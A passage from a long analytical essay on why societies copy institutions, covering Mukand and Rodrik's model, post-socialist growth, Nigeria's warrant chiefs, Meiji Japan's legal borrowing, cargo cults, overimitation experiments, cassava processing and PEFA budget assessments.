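Some lawyers object to scoring law at all. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt points out in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants* that a questionnaire about whether a country has a certain rule can miss a different rule that serves the same purpose. She still finds the transplant effect more convincing on many points than the theory that legal families explain economic performance. The evidence supports that comparison better than it supports any particular figure for lost income.

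### A model of copying and experimenting

*In Search of the Holy Grail* (Mukand and Rodrik 2002, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2005) offers a mathematical explanation of why governments keep copying institutions despite the harm a poor fit can do. The paper is about governments, but any group with a successful example to copy, including a group of AI agents, faces a similar choice.

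The model reduces a country's history, geography and culture to a single point, *z*, on a circle. The circle is two units around, so no two countries are more than one unit apart. A policy or institution, *a*, is also a point on the circle, and it works best in a country located at the same point. National income is

*y* = −θ(*a* − *z*)²

where θ determines how much a poor fit costs. The highest possible income is zero, and every other result is a loss. A leader has already found the policy that suits it perfectly, so its income is zero.

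A follower at distance *d* from the leader can copy the leader's policy, with a known loss of θ*d*². Or it can experiment by aiming for its own ideal policy, which it misses by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ². The average loss is then θσ², however far away the leader is. Experimenting also imposes a further loss, *K*, on the government but not on the country.

The country as a whole gains from copying only if *d* is at most σ. But its government will copy whenever

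*d* ≤ √(σ² + *K*/θ)

Suppose θ is 100, σ is 0.2 and *K* is 5. The country then loses 4 on average from an experiment, but the government loses 9. The government will copy at any distance up to 0.3, although copying helps the country only up to 0.2.

| Distance from the leader | Loss from copying | Average loss from experimenting | What the government does | Country's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | Copies | 1 |
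| 0.25 | 6.25 | 4 | Copies | 6.25 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 4 | Experiments | 4 on average |

The near neighbour does best because the leader's policy almost suits it. The distant country would lose so much by copying that its government experiments despite the private loss. The country in between does worst because its government copies a policy that suits it badly. Results also vary more among distant countries, because a lucky experiment that misses by 0.05 causes a loss of only 0.25, while one that misses by 0.4 causes a loss of 16.

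The dip in the middle depends entirely on *K*. Without this private cost, the government at 0.25 would experiment, and no country would expect to lose more than 4. Mukand and Rodrik derive the cost from voters' suspicion. Citizens in their full model cannot tell whether their government is honest, but they can see that the leading country's policy leaves little room for theft. A government that tries something else looks more likely to be corrupt and may lose office. Foreign investors could similarly punish unorthodox policies by withdrawing their money. As in isomorphic mimicry, governments copy partly for legitimacy, but here an honest government puts the copied policy fully into practice and the country still loses.

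The same pressure helps countries close to the leader, where it pushes even corrupt governments to adopt a policy that suits the country and limits stealing.

Two of the model's assumptions favour copying. The first is that a policy that prevents corruption in one country will prevent it everywhere, and the second is that a tested policy carries no risk when another country adopts it. In practice, officials can bungle a borrowed policy as easily as a new one. If the model included a separate random error for copying, fewer countries would benefit from it.

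### Formerly socialist countries after 1989

Mukand and Rodrik tested the model on 32 countries that had abandoned socialism, 25 of them in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Most needed new institutions quickly and had an obvious leader in Western Europe. The researchers used distance from Brussels to represent differences in history and conditions, and compared it with average growth in income per person from the end of socialism to 1999. The relationship was U-shaped, with the worst growth at intermediate distances. Income per person grew by 3.4 percent a year in Poland, 727 miles from Brussels, and shrank by 11 percent a year in Moldova, 1,140 miles from Brussels.

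Averaging the growth rates in their data by distance gives a less tidy picture:

| Distance from Brussels | Countries | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 miles | 11 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | −0.2% |
| 1,001 to 2,500 miles | 9 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | −6.5% |
| Over 2,500 miles | 5 in former Soviet Central Asia | −6.4% |
| Over 2,500 miles | 7 others, mostly in Africa | 0.3% |

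Countries that were close had a clear advantage. The recovery at long distances comes mainly from countries such as Mozambique and Ethiopia, most of which had been socialist for a much shorter time. When Mukand and Rodrik accounted for years under socialism, the U-shape remained in the full sample but was about half as steep. They also found a U-shape among the 25 European and former Soviet countries alone. However, they fitted a type of curve that tends to turn upwards when growth falls steeply and then levels off, as it does in the first three rows.

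Mukand and Rodrik left out China and Vietnam because neither had formally renounced socialism. Including them would have strengthened the result, since both are far from Brussels, grew very fast and used unorthodox policies.

It is also uncertain whether distant countries experimented. Mukand and Rodrik describe the Central Asian governments as more cautious than Russia about privatisation and free prices, which is not quite the same as trying something new. They measured imitation of Western Europe with an index of reform from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The index predicted growth on its own, but was no longer statistically significant once they included distance. They acknowledge that such ratings can be biased, because experts tend to rate a country's reforms higher when its economy is doing well.

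Distance from Brussels may also matter for reasons unrelated to institutional fit. *Geography, geopolitics, and policy in the performance of transition economies* attributes about 86 percent of the variation in income per person across 28 such countries in 2015 to years of EU membership, distance from Düsseldorf, and oil and gas revenue. A Polish factory can sell to Germany more cheaply than a Kazakh one, whatever institutions either country has copied. Several countries in the middle of the range, including Moldova, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, also fought wars in the early 1990s. The test's results are consistent with the model, but they cannot separate the effect of institutional fit from those of trade and war.

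### The warrant chiefs of south-eastern Nigeria

The history of one transplant can show more directly which conditions were missing. In 1903 British forces occupied the Sokoto Caliphate, a large Muslim state in what is now northern Nigeria. Frederick Lugard, the head of the colonial administration, had far too few officials to govern it, so he ruled through its emirs. They accepted British authority and gave up the slave trade, and in return kept much of their government, including Islamic law on marriage and inheritance. The British called this indirect rule. According to *The Land Has Changed*, a history of colonial eastern Nigeria, German and French administrators copied the system, and British officials became convinced it would work throughout Nigeria.

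Indirect rule worked in northern Nigeria partly because people already obeyed the emirs. Most Igbo communities in the south-east had no comparable ruler, and hereditary chiefs were rare, so the British created chiefs. They chose men from the villages and gave each one a warrant to sit on a Native Court and a cap as his sign of office.

Adiele Afigbo's history of the warrant chiefs begins in 1891, before the conquest of Sokoto, so the northern emirates were not the original template. But success in the north strengthened an existing belief that some form of chieftaincy could be found all over Africa. One trading company agent thought he had found it among the Igbo, but he had mistaken an honorary title for a political office. A free man with land could gain such a title by giving presents and holding a feast.

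The British varied their methods by region. In *Navigating the Colonial Terrain through Protest Movements*, Chuku distinguishes the Sole Native Authorities of the south-west from the warrant chiefs of the south-east. But in the south-east, the British kept the feature that suited the area least, a single man through whom the government could give orders.

In 1928 the government introduced a direct tax on men. The following year a district officer, Captain Cook, decided that the tax rolls were incomplete and ordered a new count that included wives, children and livestock. He did not need these figures to set the tax. In the town of Oloko, the warrant chief, Okugo, sent a schoolteacher to do the counting. On 23 November 1929 the teacher told a woman named Nwanyeruwa, who was pressing palm oil, to count her goats and sheep. She asked him whether his mother had been counted, and they came to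 blows.

Women in the area already suspected that the government meant to tax them. They sent palm leaves from village to village to call for help, and thousands came to Oloko to "sit on" Okugo. This was a customary punishment in which women surrounded a man's house, danced and sang insults. According to the historian Margery Perham's 1937 account, reprinted in the American Historical Association's *Riot or Rebellion?*, the women demanded Okugo's cap, and the district officer threw it to them. A court sentenced Okugo to two years in prison for assault.

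The protest then spread over about 6,000 square miles. Women attacked Native Courts in sixteen places, wrecked or burned most of them, and looted European stores. Soldiers and police fired on crowds, and on two days in December they killed around fifty people. *The Land Has Changed* puts the total at fifty-three women. The British remember these events as the Aba Riots, but the women called them the Women's War.

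In Perham's account, chiefs and officials repeatedly assured the women that they would not have to pay the tax, but the women did not believe them. Fifty of them took a train to Port Harcourt to question the senior British official in the province. Indirect rule depended on intermediaries whose word people trusted, but a warrant and a cap only gave a man the right to speak for the government.

Falling palm oil prices also contributed to the unrest, because women relied on the trade to feed their families. In a 1925 protest, women had complained about food prices and demanded an end to the Native Courts. A new tax during a slump might have caused unrest under any form of local government. But the women demanded the chiefs' caps and attacked the courts, which suggests that they objected to the institution too.

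Perham found it encouraging that the authorities accepted that defects in their government had largely caused the revolt. Davies recounts in *The Aba Women's Rebellion* that a commission of inquiry heard 485 witnesses over 38 days, and that only about 100 of the witnesses were women. The British abolished the warrant chiefs in 1930 and, according to *Warrant Chiefs, Africa*, replaced them with courts that drew on precolonial forms of government.

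### Borrowing in Meiji Japan

Japan also borrowed under foreign pressure, but its own government controlled the process. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, it modelled its postal service on Britain's, its police on France's, and its army first on France's and later on Germany's. It adapted all of them to local conditions. It expanded the post cheaply by appointing local notables as postmasters, many of whom worked from their own homes, and it recruited many policemen from the former samurai, a class with experience of arms and administration. The army's victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905 are good evidence that it had gained real fighting ability as well as a European appearance.

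Japan's legal reforms followed a similar course over about thirty years. Berkowitz and colleagues describe how the government reorganised the courts in the 1870s and let judges introduce elements of Western law case by case before it enacted full codes. Early drafts followed French law, but the final civil code drew mainly on German law and left room for local custom. John Henry Wigmore, a Western observer at the time, concluded that the new codes did not conflict with existing custom.

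Independence did not guarantee this kind of care. Thailand was also never colonised, but French and Belgian advisers helped write its codes, and Berkowitz and colleagues class it as unreceptive. They class Turkey the same way, although Kemal Atatürk's government chose to copy Swiss law.

Japan later imposed its own codes on Korea and Taiwan, which allows an unusual comparison between a country that chose its laws and places that had the same laws imposed on them. In the ratings from the early 1980s, Japan's judiciary scored 10 out of 10 for efficiency and Taiwan's scored 6.75. The gap is in the expected direction, but Japan was also richer and had been a democracy for decades, while Taiwan was still under martial law. Japan's success is also hard to attribute to how it borrowed, because a government able to study several foreign systems and revise its drafts for decades was already capable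 before it borrowed anything.

### Watson and Legrand on legal borrowing

Legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether law can move between societies. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt traces the modern dispute to a 1973 lecture by Otto Kahn-Freund. He compared some laws to a carburettor, which a mechanic can fit to another car, and others to a kidney, which a new body may reject. He thought political differences had become the main obstacle to transplanting laws, especially in fields such as labour law, where organised interests are powerful.

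The legal historian Alan Watson replied that borrowing was a main source of legal change and often succeeded even when the borrowers knew nothing about the society that produced the law. His best evidence was Roman law, which shaped the civil law of much of Europe many centuries later, under completely different political and social conditions. Watson explained this partly by the habits of lawyers, who would rather cite a respected foreign authority than present a rule as their own invention, though borrowing also saves time and effort.

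Pierre Legrand took the opposite view in his 1997 article "The Impossibility of Legal Transplants". He argued that a rule includes its meaning, which depends on the culture of the people who interpret it. A country that copies a foreign statute therefore imports only a "meaningless form of words". Its courts then give those words their own meaning, which creates a new rule worded like the original.

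Watson and Legrand are partly arguing about different things. Watson shows that legal texts and concepts move between legal systems. Legrand can accept this and still hold that a rule's meaning changes when it is borrowed, but that change does not establish that the rule will work badly. A Japanese judge may understand a German clause differently from a German judge and still use it to settle disputes fairly and predictably.

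If the transplant effect is real, it counts against the strongest version of each position. Borrowed law can work, since receptive countries did as well as the countries the law came from. But unreceptive countries did worse, so borrowers who ignore their own circumstances take a serious risk. Legrand could still say that the successful borrowers had made new law out of foreign materials, which seems a fair description of Japan.

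Gunther Teubner, a legal sociologist, proposed replacing the word "transplant" with "irritant". In his view, a foreign rule disturbs the law around it and the parts of society connected to that law, causing changes that nobody planned, rather than taking hold unchanged or falling out of use. Adopting the same rule can therefore make two countries less alike. Teubner's example was good faith, a principle from continental contract law that European legislation brought into British law.

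### Institutional monocropping

Even if each country borrows sensibly, the world may lose something when they all borrow from the same place. The sociologist Peter Evans called the spread of Anglo-American institutions in the 1990s "institutional monocropping", after planting a single crop everywhere. He argued that local deliberation was important for making institutions fit the places that adopt them.

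Chang also argues in *Stranger than Fiction?* that a standard template often comes with a single official purpose. Many economists, for instance, treat controlling inflation as the only job of a central bank and so neglect what it could do for development. But he thinks countries that develop late can save much of the effort of inventing institutions by copying them, provided they adapt what they copy.

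Mukand and Rodrik's model suggests another drawback of monocropping. A successful experiment gives other countries a new example to follow, as China's reforms did for Vietnam, but the government that takes the risk gets no reward for helping them. Countries therefore experiment too little. New examples can come only from countries whose governments are still trying something different, and in the model those are the countries for which the current leading example is least useful as a guide.

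## Cargo cults and copying without knowing the cause

Mukand and Rodrik assume that a government can copy another country's policy exactly. In practice, copiers may see that an institution works without knowing which parts make it work, so they copy what they can see. Writers often illustrate this with the cargo cult, a name Europeans gave to religious and political movements in Melanesia, the Pacific island group that includes Papua New Guinea, Vanuatu and Fiji. The popular story misrepresents those movements, and an observer could easily misjudge other copied institutions in the same way.

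### The imitation airstrip

The physicist Richard Feynman told the best-known version of the cargo cult story to graduating students at the California Institute of Technology in *Cargo Cult Science* (1974). He said, without naming an island or a witness, that South Sea islanders had seen aeroplanes land with supplies during the war and wanted this to happen again. They made runways, lit fires along the sides and built a hut for a man who wore wooden headphones with bamboo bars for antennas. "The form is perfect," Feynman said, but no planes landed.

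Feynman's main concern was research that follows the procedures of science but lacks its honesty. He thought scientists should report everything that might make their results wrong, including other possible explanations. His best example was a 1937 experiment by a man named Young, who tried to teach rats to enter the third door along from wherever he released them in a corridor. The rats kept returning to the door where they had last found food. Young painted the doors alike, disguised the smells and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell the doors apart by the sound of the floor until he laid the corridor on sand. According to Feynman, later researchers ignored this discovery and went on running rats without the precautions needed to make their results meaningful.

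### Vailala and Tanna

The anthropologist Lamont Lindstrom describes the movements themselves in *Cargo cults* (2018). "Cargo" comes from *kago*, the word for goods or supplies in the region's pidgin languages. Typically, a prophet announced that ancestors or other powerful beings would bring cargo if people lived in harmony and performed certain rituals. Some rituals borrowed from Europeans, especially flags, marching and drilling. Lindstrom mentions followers who expected cargo planes and others who built storage sheds near cemeteries, but no imitation runways or control towers. Some followers may have built them, but they were not a usual feature of these movements.

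One of the earliest known cases occurred around Vailala, in the Australian Territory of Papua, where the government anthropologist F. E. Williams investigated in 1922. People there expected the spirits of their ancestors to return on ghostly steamships loaded with goods. They abandoned the traditional initiation ceremony for men and destroyed ritual objects. They also marched, drilled, danced ecstatically and mimed Australian tea parties at tables covered in flowers. Colonial officials called this the "Vailala Madness", and Williams adopted the name. Lett (1935), in *"Vailala Madness"*, still called it a wave of religious fanaticism.

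Like Feynman's hut, the tea parties reproduced a foreign scene in detail. But someone who only wanted to attract a ship would have little reason to copy a tea table. The tea parties make more sense as a way of welcoming the dead, or of claiming equal standing with the Australians who sat at such tables, though neither reading is certain.

In the late 1930s, people on Tanna, an island in what is now Vanuatu, began to speak of a shadowy figure called John Frum. He told his followers to return to their original lands, to dance and to drink kava, a mildly psychoactive drink made from a pepper plant. Men drank it and communed with their ancestors, often where those ancestors were buried, and Presbyterian missionaries had tried to stop them. The movement therefore began largely as a defence of local custom, before there were any wartime airstrips to imitate.

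John Frum also foretold American help. In 1942 American forces landed in the archipelago and set up bases, so his followers had some reason to trust the prophecy. They later added military elements to their rituals. On 15 February 1957 their leaders raised two red flags they had saved from American ammunition dumps, and the date became the movement's main annual holiday. Followers danced through the night every Friday. Their talk of cargo shifted from money and goods to local autonomy and then to economic development projects.

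### Disputes about the movements' purpose

Some early anthropologists took the desire for cargo literally. Lucy Mair wrote in 1948 that the movements came from hopeless envy of the European standard of living. Others pointed out that many Melanesians already believed that producing anything took spiritual as well as human effort. If ancestors governed the fertility of gardens, they could also have a part in making steel axes. On that assumption, it was sensible to ask them for goods through ritual, even though the ritual was unlikely to work.

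Colonial rule gave people other motives. Kenelm Burridge, who worked in New Guinea in the 1950s, thought that people were seeking moral renewal because Australians mostly treated them as children or animals. Prophecies in the Mambu movement he studied promised tinned food and an end to colonial head taxes. Peter Worsley, whose 1957 survey covered about sixty movements, argued that they joined "previously hostile and separate groups" into a new unity. A prophet who spoke for a power above the gods of any one clan could lead several clans at once. Worsley also saw the movements as an early form of class struggle, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Cargo Cults*. Their later history gives some support to the political reading. Paliau Maloat, who led a movement in the Admiralty Islands, won a seat in Papua New Guinea's pre-independence parliament in 1968.

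The term "cargo cult" first appeared in print in November 1945, in a letter to the magazine *Pacific Islands Monthly* from Norris Mervyn Bird, a colonial resident. He worried that a more liberal administration and Christian teaching about equality would unsettle local people. Dalton's *Cargo Cults* describes the original term as a colonial stereotype of irrational native behaviour. Nancy McDowell objected in 1988 that it grouped together movements with little in common, and Martha Kaplan argued that Fiji's Tuka movement was not a cult and was not about cargo. The stereotype can still do political harm. Some writers have applied it to West Papua's movement for independence from Indonesia, which makes the movement's demands easier to dismiss.

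Other anthropologists defend the term as a way to compare events that did share features. They have a point, because many followers did want manufactured goods, and treating every request for tinned food as a demand for independence would also misrepresent them. But outside anthropology the term is mostly an insult. Lindstrom, in *Even More Strange Stories of Desire*, calls it a "useful literary cudgel" for bloggers.

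Feynman judged the ritual by whether planes landed, which would be a fair test if bringing planes were its only purpose. An observer on Tanna who used that test would have recorded failure every year and missed the revival of practices that missionaries had tried to suppress. A ritual's purpose can also change while its form stays the same. Some John Frum supporters now earn a little money by performing for tourists, so a dance that once called for cargo may now be performed for income.

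Anyone judging a copied ritual should therefore ask the participants what they would count as failure and test for more than one purpose. The observer still has to name each purpose in advance, as with Merton's latent functions. For instance, if Worsley's claim about unity is right, villages that joined the same movement should have fought less or worked together more afterwards.

### Children, chimpanzees and useless steps

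Psychologists have studied more directly how people respond when they watch a procedure with useless steps. Horner and Whiten's *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees and children* (2005) tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 three- and four-year-old children in Scotland. A human demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of a box and pushed a metal rod into the hole beneath. This achieved nothing, because a barrier separated the hole from the reward. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull out the reward, which was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children.

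Every subject tried both an opaque box and a clear one that showed the rod hitting the barrier. The researchers measured the share of each subject's rod insertions that went into the useless top hole. The table gives the median for each group.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
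| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees copied the useless step when they could not see what it did and mostly dropped it when they could, while children copied it either way. In a pilot study, children had said that the game was about copying, so in the main experiment the demonstrator told them to get the sticker however they liked and left the room while a hidden camera recorded them. The children usually put the bolt and door back before calling the demonstrator, which removed any visible sign that they had copied.

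The groups were small, with six chimpanzees or eight children in each row of the table. The demonstrator was always human, and children may find an adult human a more natural teacher than chimpanzees do. Even so, the chimpanzees' results show that copying a useless step is not always a sign of poor reasoning, since they copied it mainly when they could not tell it was useless.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried hard to stop children from copying useless actions. They trained 63 children, aged three to five, to spot such actions. An adult might tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, then praise the child for saying that the feather was unnecessary. After the training, the adult used a useless action while taking a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, then left the child alone to get the turtle out. Another 62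 children had the same training but did not see the adult open any of the new objects.

Few of the children in the second group touched the useless parts. Watching the adult raised the odds of touching them about 147-fold on one object, 22-fold on another and 5-fold on the third. Children who had done best in training copied just as much as the rest. When the experimenter later pretended that the study was over and asked each child to check quickly whether the turtles were in place, copying fell substantially on only one object. In another experiment, the adult told 29 children to leave out anything silly he might do, but they copied as often as before.

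Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes. To test this, they had an adult perform the useless action on one half of an object and the useful action on the other. Children often copied the useless action when a connector joined the halves. When a gap separated the halves, so that the useless action could not physically affect the other half, children performed it about as often as those who had seen no demonstration. This is hard to explain if children copy just for fun, although the difference was only narrowly statistically significant.

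Other researchers give social norms a larger role. On one account that Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) discuss, children see the extra actions as part of the proper way to do the task, which everyone ought to follow. Adults also copy useless steps. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had an actor pose as a visitor and open it. Most children and adults who watched copied every useless action, although nobody had asked them to and they did not know they were in an experiment. Copying may be less automatic in some societies, since Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, report differences between hunter-gatherers and farmers in the Congo Basin. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* also urges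 caution about general conclusions because researchers use such different tasks and scoring methods.

### Cassava and the case for not asking why

The evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich makes a strong case for copying without understanding in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. Part of his case, recounted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, is that European explorers stranded in unfamiliar places usually starved, often surrounded by food they did not know how to find or prepare. Their intelligence was a poor substitute for the methods local people had inherited.

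His main example is cassava, a starchy root that is one of the most important foods in the tropics. Its cells store chemicals that react and release cyanide when an animal chews the root or a cook crushes it. The Conversation explains that a large dose kills and that repeated small doses permanently damage the nervous system.

The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make bitter cassava safe to eat by scraping, grating and further processing it over several days. This work takes Tukanoan women about a quarter of their day, according to a passage from Henrich's book quoted in *Cassavas*, an online discussion. New Liturgical Movement (2021) quotes Henrich's observation that societies in the Americas that have eaten bitter cassava for thousands of years show no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning.

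Henrich's argument depends on the delay before the harm appears. Boiling cassava removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate illness. A cook who only boiled it would save hours, see her family eat happily and conclude that the other steps were superstition. Chronic poisoning might appear years later, and nobody would connect it with the change. Henrich calls practices like this causally opaque, because the people who depend on them cannot easily see how they work. Someone who copies such a practice faithfully does better than someone who drops every step without an obvious purpose.

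But the women may understand more than this account suggests. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, question whether cassava processing is an example of blind copying. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, a study of Tukanoan farming, found that women chose among varieties mainly according to the food they wanted to make. A cook who knows that a certain step makes better bread has a reason to keep it, even if she has never heard of cyanide. Her reason differs from a toxicologist's, but it protects her family just as well, as long as the step that makes better bread also makes it safe.

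### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in Lille in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, with a weight that could slide along each one. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and where the wheel's centre of mass lay at the start. Participants worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next person in the chain.

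The wheels' average speed on each person's last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. Participants then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first people in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last 4.5, so the wheels had improved without any measurable gain in understanding. People could start from an arrangement that already worked, try a change and see at once whether it helped.

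In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, but this did not noticeably speed up improvement. Most theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited a theory about one factor tended to explore that factor and learn less about the other. An explanation passed on with a practice can therefore discourage people from trying things the explanation leaves out.

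In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a team in Lyon disputed the finding about understanding. They pointed out that the original test offered a "no difference" answer that was always wrong. Participants who assumed that each answer was right about equally often would have chosen it for about a third of the questions, which could have hidden what they knew. The team rebuilt the wheel, used longer tests without that option and found that understanding rose along with speed.

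*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, run with 90 people in Gothenburg. The researchers reproduced the Lille results but argued that the experiment records what people do, not how they think. That objection weakens any claim that participants reasoned little. It doesn't affect the practical result, which is that wheels approached their maximum speed in all three experiments even though most people could not have fully explained why.

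### When copying without understanding works

Someone who copies a procedure without understanding it has to decide whether to keep each puzzling step. Suppose the step has a probability *p* of being necessary, leaving out a necessary step causes a loss *L*, and performing it costs *c*. Keeping the step is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *L* > *c*

The useless step on the puzzle box took a few seconds, so even a small chance that it mattered could justify it. Processing cassava takes hours every day, but skipping it could harm a family's health. A new government department is expensive, and whether it is worth copying depends heavily on *p*.

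The history of a practice gives some idea of *p*. If people have kept what worked and dropped what did not, a surviving step has a fair chance of being useful, though useless steps that take little effort or money can also survive. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* describes selective copying of successful solutions as sufficient for improvement. But the selection has to depend on results, and it does not when funders reward ministries for resembling Danish ones.

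Copying without knowing the cause also requires conditions to stay roughly the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* illustrates this with Plato's traveller to Larissa, who is better off knowing why a road is the right one as well as which road to take. A traveller who knows only which road to take will still arrive if it is open. If a bridge has collapsed, a traveller who knows that the road was right because it followed the river can look for another way along the valley. Similarly, a Tukanoan cook who moved somewhere with different varieties of cassava might not know which steps she could safely change.

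Copying also fails when the copier can't see all the necessary parts. The demonstrator at the puzzle box performed every action needed to get the reward, so a child who copied everything would include the right ones. Someone watching a wartime airstrip could see the runway and the man with headphones, but not the factories, the fuel supply or the officer who had ordered the flight. Institutions often have hidden parts too. A foreign delegation can copy the law that makes a central bank independent, but may never notice that the finance minister habitually refrains from calling the governor to influence decisions.

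People also get far fewer chances to test an institution than a wheel. A participant in Gothenburg finished the session in about half an hour and learned the wheel's time after every run. A disputed succession may test a constitution only once in a generation, and by then so much else will have changed that nobody can be sure which clause made the difference.

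## How researchers detect form without function in states

Few events clearly test whether a state's institutions work, so researchers who suspect that an institution has form without function usually look for a mismatch between what its rules require and what people do. The rules are easy to find, so the methods differ mainly in their sources of information about behaviour, each of which leaves something out.

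### Budget systems in 31 African countries

The largest body of evidence concerns public financial management, which is how governments plan, spend and account for their money. In 2005 the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the European Commission and four European governments launched a common way to assess it, called Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability (PEFA). Before then, donors had sent poor countries overlapping missions that gave inconsistent advice (Hadley and Miller, *PEFA*, 2016).

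An assessment team of officials and consultants grades a government from A to D on several dozen narrow questions, or dimensions. An A means the government meets an internationally recognised standard, and a C means a basic level of performance. The team must justify each grade with evidence, mostly official documents. By the end of 2024, teams had completed 750 assessments of national and local governments, according to PEFA (2025).

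In *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?*, Andrews (2010) used the grades of 31 African governments to find where their systems were weakest. He converted the letters to numbers, from 4 for an A to 1 for a D, excluded the dimensions about budget outcomes and donors, and sorted the remaining 64 in three ways.

Three people, working independently, first sorted the dimensions into law and practice. They classed a dimension as law if a government could earn a C mainly by having a rule or procedure. For example, a government earns a C for its budget calendar if a rudimentary calendar exists, even if officials fall far behind it. They classed a dimension as practice if a C required people to act. To earn a C for forecasting, officials must forecast at least two years ahead and renew the forecasts every year. This sorting put 26 dimensions under law and 38 under practice.

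Andrews also separated budget preparation from execution, which includes spending, accounting and audit. Finally, he separated tasks that a few central officials can do from tasks that need many people across government. For instance, a small team can analyse the national debt, but estimating future spending on schools, clinics and roads requires work by several ministries.

| Tasks compared | Average scores | Average number of countries with a D |
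|---|---|---|
| Law and practice | 2.33 and 1.91 | 6.6 and 13.5 |
| Central few and dispersed many | 2.42 and 1.97 | 5.8 and 12.9 |
| Preparation and execution | Just under 0.25 apart | 6.9 and 11 |

All three gaps were statistically significant and fit the pattern expected of hollow systems, which should do best where documents are enough to earn the grade. In the written reports behind the grades, assessors also explicitly mentioned a failure to implement rules on about 15 percent of the dimensions, and a closer reading of six reports suggested that the true share was about 22 percent.

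Parliaments averaged 2.37 for their work on draft budgets but only 1.68 for their work on audit reports. A shortage of able members would presumably affect both jobs, so it probably does not explain the gap. But parliaments cannot examine audits they have not received. Where a government scored a D for submitting its accounts on time, its parliament had a 92 percent chance of also scoring a D for examining audit reports on time. Some of the parliaments' apparent neglect therefore began with delays in other offices.

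The gap between law and practice has a similar weakness, because the two sets of dimensions cover different subjects. Nobody knows whether a C for a calendar is as hard to earn as a C for a forecast, so part of the gap may come from where PEFA's designers set the standards. Gaps are also very common. *Why distributed end users often limit public financial management reform success* (Andrews, 2014) cites a study of more than 100 developing and transitional countries, in which over 90 percent did better on central tasks than on dispersed ones. A gap alone therefore cannot identify the governments that are only keeping up appearances.

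### Mozambique and the repeat assessments

Mozambique had an unusually large gap between form and practice, despite its good reputation. Its budget system scored higher than that of any other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. It had revised its finance laws and introduced modern software that moved money more efficiently. Yet Pritchett and colleagues report that it averaged a B on dimensions that reflect form and a C on those that reflect practice. Its budget documents were exemplary, but the government knew little about what happened to the money it budgeted. Schools, clinics and powerful state-owned companies reported poorly or not at all.

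A difference of one grade is roughly twice the average in Andrews's sample, although the comparison is loose because the grades are rounded to letters. Officials in the spending ministries partly blamed the new laws and software. They said that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they did not have.

Researchers need at least two assessments of a country to tell whether practice is catching up with law. *Are Public Financial Management Systems Improving in Low and Middle Income Countries?* (Ronsholt 2011) compares first and repeat assessments in 32 countries, on average 33 months apart. Staff at the PEFA Secretariat, which Ronsholt headed, checked every pair of grades and discarded 30 percent as missing or not comparable.

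Andrews reports that in Ronsholt's results, about 45 percent of scores on centrally controlled dimensions improved and fewer than 10 percent fell, while on dispersed dimensions about 27 percent improved and over 20 percent fell. Ronsholt's own table shows a somewhat narrower difference, with a net improvement (the share that rose minus the share that fell) of 33 percent for central tasks and 11 percent for dispersed ones. Dispersed tasks had also started lower, with Ds making up 34 percent of their first grades against 13 percent for central tasks, and they fell further behind.

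Law also improved faster than practice, by a net 28 percent compared with 16 percent. But preparation and execution both improved by a net 21 percent, so the gap between them was no longer growing.

The results for law and for central control are not independent, because in the coding list that Andrews supplied to Ronsholt, most of the law dimensions are also centrally controlled and most of the practice dimensions are dispersed. The two gaps may therefore be largely the same gap. Ronsholt adds that many dimensions mix law with practice, especially at the higher grades, which makes the classification rough.

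Researchers still disagree about the longer trend. A team of World Bank specialists concluded in the IMF PFM Blog's *Is PFM Performance Still Improving?* (2026) that average scores rose moderately between 2005 and 2024. Krause, de Renzio and colleagues disputed this in *Are PEFA Scores Actually Improving?* (2026), because different countries are assessed each year and the two assessments from 2005 counted as much in the trend line as the 26 from 2010. When they used three-year averages, they found a slight fall instead of a slight rise.

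Among the 94 countries with more than one assessment, scores rose in 35, fell in 44 and stayed the same in 15. Only Georgia and the Kyrgyz Republic gained a full point. Comparing each country with itself gives better evidence than the yearly averages, although a major revision of PEFA in 2016 complicates comparisons across that date. The results fit the idea of a capability trap, but practice could have improved without raising a country's score if the assessors were looking mainly at documents.

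### Official and actual waiting times

Andrews's grades compare law on one subject with practice on another. Business permits allow a closer comparison, between the official time for a procedure and the time firms say it took.

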